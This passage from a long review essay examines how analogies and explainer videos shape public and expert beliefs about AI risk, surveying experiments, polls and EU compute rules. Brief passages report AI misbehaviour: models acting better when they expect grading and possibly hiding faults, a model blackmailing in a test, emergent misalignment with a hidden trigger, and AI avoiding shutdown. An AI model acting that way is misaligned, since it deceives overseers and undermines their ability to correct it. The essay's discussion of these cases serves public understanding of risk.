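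*The Evolution Argument Sucks* better explains when a precedent stops being useful. If most wars kill fewer than a million people, that is a reasonable starting point for predicting how many the next war will kill. It would be absurd to use it to estimate deaths in a war already under way, because even poor reports from the battlefield are better evidence. In 2005, evolution may have been among the best evidence about how trained minds generalise, but researchers can now train models and observe how they generalise.

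The essay accepts a weak version of the argument, that selecting for something can produce a creature with other goals. A commenter on the essay reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning evolution, because a low loss doesn't determine how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### What still depends on evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares don't get from squirrels to extinction in a single step. Their case needs several premises, and evolution supports some of them much better than others:

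| Premise | Evidence from evolution | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| A system can pursue something other than what training rewarded | People use contraception | The CoinRun agent ran past the coin |
| Nobody can predict what it will pursue | Ice cream and peacock tails were hard to foresee | Emergent misalignment surprised specialists, though a forecaster can now partly predict it |
| The difference grows when the system gains power | Junk food came with new technology | Little, because no model has had that much power |
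| Developers won't find and fix the problem in time | Very little, because evolution had no developers | Mixed: they have corrected many faults, but models may behave better when they expect grading |
| Everyone dies | None | None directly |

The first premise no longer depends on the analogy with evolution, because experiments on models support it better. The claim that power widens the difference depends most on the analogy and is the hardest to test safely. The last premise rests on further arguments about what a very powerful system would do. In this account, extinction would be a side effect of the AI pursuing something that seems pointless to people.

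The main disagreement is perhaps over whether developers could fix the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method for controlling AI has to work the first time developers use it on a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp boundary. They expect many systems of intermediate power, somewhat like Microsoft in that nobody could easily shut them down but they couldn't take over the world. Developers could learn from those systems' failures, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This would be less reassuring if those systems concealed their faults, and the experiments on grader beliefs give some reason to worry that they might.

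Barnett and colleagues also argue that the book makes no testable predictions. Its supplement does cite odd behaviour by real models, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and a period when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares consider this evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are very human, and that such behaviour is rare. These cases don't show alien motives, but a powerful system with ordinary human vices could still do great harm.

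Their own reassuring argument also depends on an analogy. If a colleague brings in cookies, they write, she could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. That is sensible advice about colleagues, because people have long experience of other people's motives, but they have much less experience of AI systems. The comparison would be closer if the colleague brought cookies only when she thought her manager was assessing her generosity, because these systems went through many rounds of training to seem helpful.

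### A test for any analogy

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, a character called Simplicia asks why anyone would expect to judge the problem without studying how AI works in detail. An analogy can still be useful to people who will never study AI, if they know how far to trust it. A simple test is to name the mechanism the two things share, a prediction that follows from it, and a case where the comparison would fail.

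The prediction should be about something other than doom. In the forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a defender of the analogy offers several examples. One is that attackers who search for inputs that fool a model usually beat the developers who try to block them, which resembles the arms races common in evolution. That prediction can at least be checked, but it would be more impressive if someone had made it from biology before researchers observed the pattern in models.

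The analogies in this dispute do fairly well on modest predictions:

| Analogy | Shared mechanism | Prediction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a dog treats | Reward makes the preceding behaviour more likely | Training strengthens whatever earned reward, including flattery | The dog stops sitting when the treats stop, but a released model keeps its habits |
| Evolution | Selection keeps whatever worked | Habits that once went along with success can persist when they no longer help | A squirrel can't understand genetic fitness, but a language model can describe what its developers want |
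| Breeding dogs | Someone chooses which traits to favour | The chosen traits spread, along with unexpected side effects | Breeders have to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight |
| Raising a child | Experience changes the network that produces behaviour | The learner mostly picks up the values it encounters | Learning to write insecure code made a model admire Hitler, which would be strange in a programmer |

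This dispute doesn't show that analogies have distorted anyone's beliefs about risk, because nobody in it measured what ordinary readers conclude from them, but it does show which conclusions would go too far. Marta could reasonably infer from evolution that a chatbot's good behaviour might not last if it gained new powers. The book goes much further when it calls a powerful AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and no shared mechanism in the table supports a probability that extreme. She also can't infer from well-behaved dogs or well-brought-up children that the probability of disaster is low.

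## Experiments that explained AI to people and measured what changed

Nobody in the dispute over squirrels and dog treats measured what ordinary readers concluded from the analogies. Other researchers have explained AI to people, in one case with a video much like Marta's, and then questioned them. They mostly asked about trust and people's sense of understanding, and only occasionally about danger.

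### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Marta's case. The researchers recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI in November 2024 and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. Each video lasted just under five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data. In the remaining part, the machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks it suits, and the companion video described it as a possible social partner with intentions.

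Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had watched a video gave an average rating of 2.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.44 among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But the viewers were more confident in their ratings, with an average confidence of 4.95 compared with 4.47.

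The second step of the three-step hypothesis predicts something like this, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Chen and colleagues didn't score the ratings as right or wrong, and for a capacity such as having intentions there is no agreed answer to score against. A viewer who would have guessed that chatbots don't feel tired may have learned a good reason to think so, and should then be more confident. Also, the comparison group watched no video. Showing them one on another subject would have helped separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of spending longer on the survey.

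The videos had different effects, although the average across them was flat. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, so the machine and tool groups must have averaged about 2.39. The video mentioned only five of the 40 capacities, and its effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers had inferred capacities that it never mentioned. The effect reappeared in a second experiment with 604 people in August 2025.

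This supports part of the first step, since an explainer changed people's beliefs about AI in ways that went beyond its content. It is less clear that the new beliefs were false. Viewers of the companion video averaged 2.15 for the group of capacities that included having intentions and being self-aware, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. Most of these viewers evidently still doubted that a language model has such capacities.

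Marta's video most resembled the machine version, which didn't detectably change beliefs about mental capacities. Compared with no video, that version raised people's confidence that they could get a language model to do what they want, from 4.70 to 5.15, and made their overall feelings about language models more positive, from 4.48 to 4.98. Some of that confidence may have been unjustified, since learning how a model generates text gives people little practice in writing requests, but the researchers didn't test this. The more positive feelings come closest to the third step, though people can like chatbots and still worry about what more powerful systems might do.

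The second experiment also tested whether people agreed with a model's answers. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, in every combination of the two. One answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned. Participants agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had watched. But those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% of its consistent answers and only 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all the groups.

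The video made viewers less willing to accept contradictory answers. That is a benefit, because a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer, but it wouldn't necessarily have improved anyone's score, since half of the contradictory answers were correct. The finding is some evidence against the view that simple explainers just make people complacent, even though the same video also made viewers warmer towards language models and more confident that they could steer them.

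Experience with Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's effect. Among people who had seen that video, ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning averaged 5.83 for those who gave them before using Theta and 5.41 for those who gave them afterwards. Using an unreliable system may correct some of what a video suggests, though the researchers found no such drop when they combined the results for all three videos.

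### Ten answers instead of one

An explainer can also show people how a model behaves. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people at a university read GPT-4's answers to a question. Each person read a single answer and two sets of ten answers, one set with similar passages highlighted. Some saw the single answer first and others saw it last. The researchers hoped the variation would reveal that the model draws its words from a probability distribution, and so make it seem less human and less authoritative.

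The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed, but with 19 participants, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. The interviews are more informative, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same display. When GPT-4 gave conflicting answers to a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother, one participant decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Other participants said that varied answers made the model seem more knowledgeable or more lifelike.

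When the answers agreed, one participant inferred that the model might be "drawing from a reliable source or database". The demonstration accurately showed a system that samples its words, yet it led this participant towards the belief that chatbots look up their answers. A single interview can't show how common this inference is, but it illustrates how an explainer without errors could still lead to a mistaken belief.

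Agreement between repeated answers is also weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, ten attempts will all produce that answer about 60% of the time. Someone who learns to test a chatbot by repeating the question will catch errors that vary between attempts but can miss those the chatbot makes consistently.

### Felt understanding and tested understanding

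Some research on explainable AI, unlike these two experiments, tested whether people understood the model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The display shaded facts about the borrower red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

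In an online study, 107 people examined a set of predictions without the explanatory shading and rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 on a seven-point scale. The average rose to 4.75 after they explored the shaded version and hardly changed after they wrote an explanation of the model (4.61) or took a test on it (4.63). After they saw their test results, it fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen the shading.

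The test asked participants to predict the model's decisions about new borrowers. Six questions had five options and two had three, so someone guessing would get about 1.9 of the eight right, and participants averaged 2.66. The researchers had told them that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each feature, such as education or credit history. The average participant rated their own understanding slightly above 4 but got only a third of the predictions right.

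This is better evidence for the second step than the confidence ratings in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because it shows that the same people were confident and performed poorly. But nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so it can't show that the explanation raised confidence more than accuracy. Some of the rise in ratings may also have come from spending more time with the predictions. The explanation also covered one lending model, whereas Marta's video was about language models in general.

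Chromik and colleagues also ran a supervised version with 40 people, in which writing an explanation was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. These participants spent about 11 minutes writing, while those online spent under 7. Asking viewers to explain what they have learned may not expose the gaps in their understanding unless they make a serious attempt.

In a more recent experiment, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people seven charts of how various models reached their predictions, once alone and once with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised people's ratings of their understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people who seldom used such charts.

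The researchers didn't test comprehension, and they acknowledge that the text could have created an illusion of understanding. In their statistical analysis, the rise in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. This is consistent with the idea that feeling informed makes people trust a system, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers never varied felt understanding separately. The text may also have increased trust more directly, by giving readers evidence that a system performs well without explaining how it works. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. According to its text on a factory inspection system, the system's heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%.

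People can also learn less from the explanation they find easier to understand. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found a transparent explanation of the algorithm easier to understand than one based on the method behind Chromik's shading, but they scored higher on tests of understanding when given the second explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) suggests why. With the explanations they found easiest, people understood what was stated but misjudged what was left out. Marta made the same kind of mistake when she understood next-word prediction and filled in the rest herself.

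But explanations don't always inflate confidence. Most of the novices in *Better Together?* (2024) reported no change in their level of understanding after a set of explanations, even though they described in their own words how it had improved. They had seen how much there was to know and had raised their standard for good understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a case in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their scores on tests of understanding but didn't significantly change how well they felt they understood. The effect may depend on how much the learner already knows. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites research in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did and were more prone to unjustified satisfaction with them.

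Feeling informed may change what people do. Cadario (2020) reports that an online advertisement for a skin-cancer app got a higher click rate when it briefly explained how the algorithm worked. People may have been right to want that information. Cadario also found that they overrated their understanding of a doctor's decisions more than an algorithm's. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues that found a worse outcome. Among more than 1,500 participants, those who saw an explanation for each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong.

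### Warnings with and without a mechanism

Explanations can also make people more wary, especially if they are about what can go wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 American adults, focusing on chatbots used for health information. The comparison group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Everyone else read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example conversation. About half of them also read cards explaining what causes these risks, such as the fact that a model generates text from probabilities and can't easily trace where a statement came from.

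The risk cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks, even though both used medical examples. Adding the mechanism had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.07), but a second statistical test gave p = 0.046, so it may have made people slightly more cautious. It didn't make them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

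Adding an account of how models work had little effect on either confidence or trust, which fits poorly with the three-step hypothesis. Chen's machine video, by contrast, raised confidence and made people feel more positive. The difference may be due to purpose, since Zhou's cards explained why chatbots fail, whereas Chen's video explained how they manage to write at all. Both explanations could be accurate and still give someone who saw only one of them a one-sided view. The studies also used different measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

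Participants first answered two questions about language models. Among people who then saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The risk cards brought the trust and confidence of the least informed closer to those of the better informed. Among people who knew more, the cards raised confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot. Two questions are a crude measure of knowledge, and the researchers made many such comparisons. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

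Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether people made good decisions about when to use a chatbot, so they can't say whose confidence was justified. The pattern still fits the worry that people who know less are more certain. It also suggests that people can be overconfident about AI before anyone explains it to them.

Some readers also drew false conclusions that made AI seem more alarming. One thought an example about privacy showed an AI "able to pull a real person's medical records". Another reader objected to the mechanism cards because chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes". The cards correctly described the model itself, but this reader was probably used to a chatbot that can search the web, so the explanation seemed wrong.

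### An evening about extinction

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured beliefs about catastrophe, which differ greatly from trust in a chatbot's medical advice. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

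The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the range of 40–60% to the next one up. The average rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
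|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In about an hour, confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among people who had heard only a little before, it rose by 0.80, and they came to see AI as more dangerous. People who raised their risk estimates also tended to become more confident.

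The study had no control group, and one of the researchers was also a speaker. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares report odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift, but those odds only make chance an unlikely explanation. The study can't separate the effect of the arguments from any pressure people felt to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The changes among experts involved only two people.

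Nobody can score these estimates, so we can't prove the extra confidence is unjustified. A newcomer who had been guessing has reason to feel a little surer after hearing arguments and some replies to them. But the forecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months on the same subject without resolving their disagreement, which suggests a single evening should settle very little. The event was also mostly about arguments for danger, so it can't show how an explanation of machine learning would affect the same estimates.

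### Measuring all three steps at once

None of these experiments measured how an explanation affected all three of accuracy, confidence and beliefs about catastrophe. Chen and colleagues measured confidence but didn't score beliefs, Chromik and colleagues tested understanding but didn't ask about risk, and Kestin and Soares asked about risk but had no way to score the answers.

Combining results from different studies can lead to wrong predictions about whether an explanation will increase trust and reassure people. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that people who saw a financial AI as more humanlike tended to trust its competence more and see less risk in it, and that this pattern was stronger among people who knew less about finance. Chen's companion video made language models seem more humanlike, but its viewers trusted the models' outputs less than the tool video's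 viewers did (4.31 compared with 4.77). People may also reason differently about catastrophe than about money.

A single trial could avoid such guesses, but it would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point increase in overconfidence caused by a video. This assumes that individual scores vary about as much as they did after the natural selection text, with a standard deviation of around 22 points. Chen and colleagues had fewer than 120 people per group in their first experiment.

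The third step would be much harder to detect. Suppose a video increases the share of people with some false belief from 30% to 50%, and the belief lowers a person's estimate of catastrophic risk by 10 points. Only a fifth of the viewers have changed their belief, so the average estimate falls by 2 points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect that drop. An experiment the size of those described here could easily miss it, even if the effect on the people who were misled was substantial.

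## What the public and AI researchers believe about how AI works

People already have some picture of AI before they encounter an explainer. That picture may come from their experience of other minds, ordinary software or search engines. Surveys can show how common each picture is, but they are much weaker evidence of where it came from, because none of the results below trace a belief to a particular video or article.

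### Databases, scripts and guessed words

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighting the answers to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their public data, reports what people thought AI was doing when it responded to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
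| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

The reanalysis counts the guessing answer as correct. People chose it barely more often than the roughly 25% expected if everyone had picked at random. But they weren't picking at random, because far more of them would then have chosen the human writer. Many seem to have had something like a search engine in mind.

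Many people also pictured AI as ordinary software. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 33% answered that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. So at least 11% of people were right about how AI learns but wrong about how it replies, which fits diSessa's account of fragmented intuitions.

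Using chatbots didn't seem to help people understand how chatbots reply. Among regular users, 27% chose the guessing answer and 44% chose the database. That makes sense, because a correct reply looks the same whether the system found it or composed it. Frequent users did better on the question about learning, but the poll can't show whether they learned this by using AI or whether people who knew more about AI used it more.

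The 45% probably overstates how many people have a firm misconception. The reanalysis gives no confidence ratings, and Graham's work on survey answers suggests that many people work out a wrong answer on the spot. Also, some chatbots could search the web by then, so "looking up the exact answer" may have been the closest option for people who had seen a chatbot list its sources.

The answer counted as correct is also a simplification, since it leaves out post-training and the tools around the model. Marta would have chosen it and been counted among the informed 28%, yet she later concluded that AI can't be dangerous. People who chose the database or the script, neither of which makes plans, could conclude the same. The share of correct answers therefore doesn't measure how many people are too relaxed about AI.

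The reanalysis suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, because they think the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but the reanalysis doesn't compare trust among people who gave different answers. The usual next-word explainer is also an unlikely source of the belief, since it contradicts it. Most of these people may never have seen such an explainer, or some may have seen one and kept their old belief, as Muller's physics students did. Only the second possibility would support even a weak version of the first step of the three-step hypothesis, and the poll doesn't show which is true.

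### What Americans think of first

People asked about "AI" may also think of different things. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. Asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Only 3% mentioned search engines, so people who think a chatbot works like a search engine don't necessarily confuse the two products.

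In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Many arguments about AI danger concern these systems, so someone who answers a question about AI risk while thinking of a chatbot may be judging something quite different from what the researcher had in mind.

Americans were more likely to expect AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative (40%) than positive (16%), and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Even if thinking of AI as a database or a script reassures some people, it hasn't reassured the country as a whole. This comparison is loose, because the two polls questioned different people and a negative effect on society need not mean a catastrophe. A mistaken picture of AI can also support a worry. In the Pew survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal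 information less secure, and someone who imagines a giant database might well fear that.

The share of people who told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, although Pew dropped a short description of AI from the question in 2026. Among chatbot users, 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. This doesn't measure their confidence in understanding how chatbots work, and Pew didn't test their knowledge of either.

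### Brains, tools and fairy godmothers

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to give, in their own words, the best metaphor for how AI works, and analysed about 11,800 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. They used a language model to group similar answers, then refined the groups by hand into 20. The most common were tools (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%), followed by assistants and robots (8% each). About 1% compared AI to a god, and a similar share to characters from folklore, such as a fairy godmother.

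Some answers resembled popular explanations of AI. One person compared AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards, and another called it "a computer predicting the next word". But none of the 20 groups was about predicting text, so most people evidently did not think of that description first.

The researchers also measured whether each metaphor treated AI as human. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more likely than "it" to replace "AI" in a metaphor such as "AI is a teacher", and counted the metaphor as human-like if so. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became less common.

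This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Searchlight poll a year later, in which many people chose the database, because someone can think of AI as an assistant who looks things up. One participant's metaphor was "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". The metaphors are also uncertain evidence of how people think AI works, because the researchers told participants that the question was "not about accuracy".

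The metaphors people used for AI were correlated with their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. When Cheng and colleagues added the metaphors and their scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, these figures rose to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

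The link between humanlike metaphors and trust in AI does not show that the metaphors cause the trust. A person whose job seems at risk may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. Good experiences with a chatbot could also produce both trust and a flattering metaphor. The analysis adjusted for how often people used AI, but frequency of use doesn't measure how well AI had served them. Trust was also lower among viewers of Chen's companion video, which is another reason not to assume that a survey pattern shows what effect an explainer would have.

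### Failures that people notice and miss

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each read a scenario based on one of 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts had checked which failures the scenarios represented. In one, the user asks about a property dispute and Waso cites a nonexistent local law that lets them move their fence two feet. In another, Waso reproduces long excerpts from a paywalled news article.

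People were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, in how developers collected data or released the product. A user can discover that a law is invented by looking it up. To see why the news article is a problem, a user has to wonder how its text got into the system, and someone who thinks programmers wrote the system's rules has little reason to ask. A simple explanation of training could plausibly improve people's judgement of risk in such cases, although the researchers didn't test one.

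This finding seems to conflict with the Searchlight poll, in which only 51% correctly identified what "hallucination" means for AI. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. But the question tested knowledge of jargon, so the result doesn't support the reanalysis's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. People can know that chatbots get facts wrong without knowing the term for it. In the Pew survey, 45% of people who didn't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% as a minor one.

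The way researchers ask about AI risks may affect how much the public seems to know about them. Li and colleagues found that people named a wide range of risks when given a concrete scenario, whereas earlier work had suggested that many knew only a few. But a weakness of scenarios is that they tell people something has gone wrong. An ordinary user would get no such clue from the hidden trigger in the insecure-code experiments.

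### Less knowledge and more enthusiasm

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) measured AI knowledge with tests rather than self-ratings and found that people with lower scores were generally keener to use AI. The worry about explainers can suggest that a little knowledge is worse than none, but in that case people who know nothing about AI should be more cautious with it than people who have picked up a few facts.

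A sample of 1,006 people, chosen to resemble the American population, took a 25-question test and then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five tasks, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. People who got ten more questions right leaned about one point further towards the human on a seven-point scale. People who knew less also tended to agree that AI "seems magical". The researchers think this explains their enthusiasm, because someone who has no idea how a machine could write a joke is more impressed when it does.

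Another study, of 1,000 people, also asked about fear and about what AI can do. The results imply these average differences, on seven-point scales, between people who got five fewer of 17 questions right and everyone else they are compared with:

| Attitude | Difference for five fewer correct answers |
|---|---|
| Interest in AI products and services | +0.2 |
| Sense that AI is magical | +0.7 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | +0.4 |
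| Belief that AI is capable | −0.4 |

People who knew less about AI were both more willing to adopt it and more afraid of it, so their willingness did not show that they thought it was safe. A teacher might start using a chatbot for lesson plans and become more worried about where the technology is heading.

The enthusiasm also depended on the task. With 1,006 other participants, Tully and colleagues compared tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, with tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener than people who knew more to use it for the first kind of task, but less keen to use it for the second. This fits the explanation about magic and suggests that knowledge may help people distinguish between uses instead of making them uniformly cautious.

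These results count against the idea that a little knowledge is generally worse than none, at least for willingness to use AI. They don't fully refute it, because the researchers fitted straight lines to their data, which could miss a peak among people who know only a little. Enthusiasm may also be reasonable, since a student who finds writing hard may have more to gain from a chatbot.

Tully and colleagues also measured knowledge without changing it, so their results don't show what would happen if someone taught these people more. For example, in their comparison of 27 countries, those with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI, but the estimated relationship shrank by about 40% when the researchers adjusted for health, education and income. Part of the apparent effect of knowing about AI may have come from living in a richer country. Adjusting for other, unmeasured differences might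 have shrunk the relationship further or restored it.

Even the test of knowledge contained a debatable simplification. One of the 17 questions asked which statement best describes how AI systems can be programmed. The answer scored as correct was "they are programmed by computer code", while "they are programmed using data" counted as wrong. A viewer who had learned from Marta's video that nobody sets the weights by hand could easily get this question wrong. One question wouldn't have produced the overall result, which also appeared with the separate 25-question test, but it shows how hard it is to write an answer key for a subject people usually learn through simplifications.

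Other research links knowledge with more concern. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Knowing about a chatbot's faults is different from fearing that AI will turn against humanity, so this result and the earlier one could both be right. Together they make it unlikely that more knowledge moves every belief about risk in the same direction.

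### Researchers and the off switch

AI researchers already know basics such as what a loss function is, yet they also disagree about AI's dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey.

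The survey asked how well people knew several ideas from safety research, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

The word "always" makes the statement hard to defend, because a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights can't later switch off every copy. But people may have read the statement as a claim about whether a future AI would resist being switched off, which nobody can check yet. A gap in agreement between the public and researchers therefore doesn't directly show which group is better calibrated.

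Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, researchers who learn why an advanced system might avoid shutdown would change their minds. But it is just as plausible that concern leads researchers to learn about safety, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about oversight than those who think the off switch will work. The vocabulary of safety research also comes largely from people who take the danger seriously, so joining their community could change both what researchers know and what their colleagues expect them to think.

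The way respondents were recruited makes the second reading hard to dismiss. Only 23% of them, or about 25 people, knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, so the 15% of this group who agreed with the statement about turning AI off were about four people. Suppose that eight of the 25 were safety researchers and that all eight rejected the statement. The four who agreed would then make up 24% of the other 17. That is closer to 41%, and with so few people, the remaining difference could easily be chance. Choosing a career in safety might then account for much of the gap.

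The survey's 10% response rate is another problem because, as Field acknowledges, people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all AI researchers, and the relationship between knowledge and concern could be stronger or weaker among those who didn't reply.

Field's survey included a small experiment that randomly assigned people to read one of four passages, including a summary of safety concerns by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took under five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years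 of familiarity with a subject.

Some of the association probably comes from learning. The newcomers' higher estimates after the Harvard event suggest that arguments can change such views. But Field's survey can't show how much of the difference between researchers arose this way, and it is even weaker evidence about explainers, which usually describe how a model works without presenting the case for danger.

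The most concerned participants in the survey knew more about safety research but slightly less about standard machine learning. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the belief that badly behaved AIs can be turned off, and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans. Both had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, so a clearer account of gradient descent would probably not settle their disagreement.

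## Rules and policy arguments built on simple pictures of AI

Some AI rules look as if they rest on the same kind of simplification as Marta's video, but a simple rule is weak evidence of what lawmakers believe, because they can choose it for practical reasons. They have to write rules while experts still disagree about AI, and a company needs to know whether a law covers its model before anyone fully understands what the model can do.

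### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk". These companies must evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the duties are presumed to apply if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication or an addition. This total is called the model's training compute.

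The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough formula for many language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

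A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU's line. More parameters or more text would take it over:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU's line (10²⁵)? | Over California's line (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
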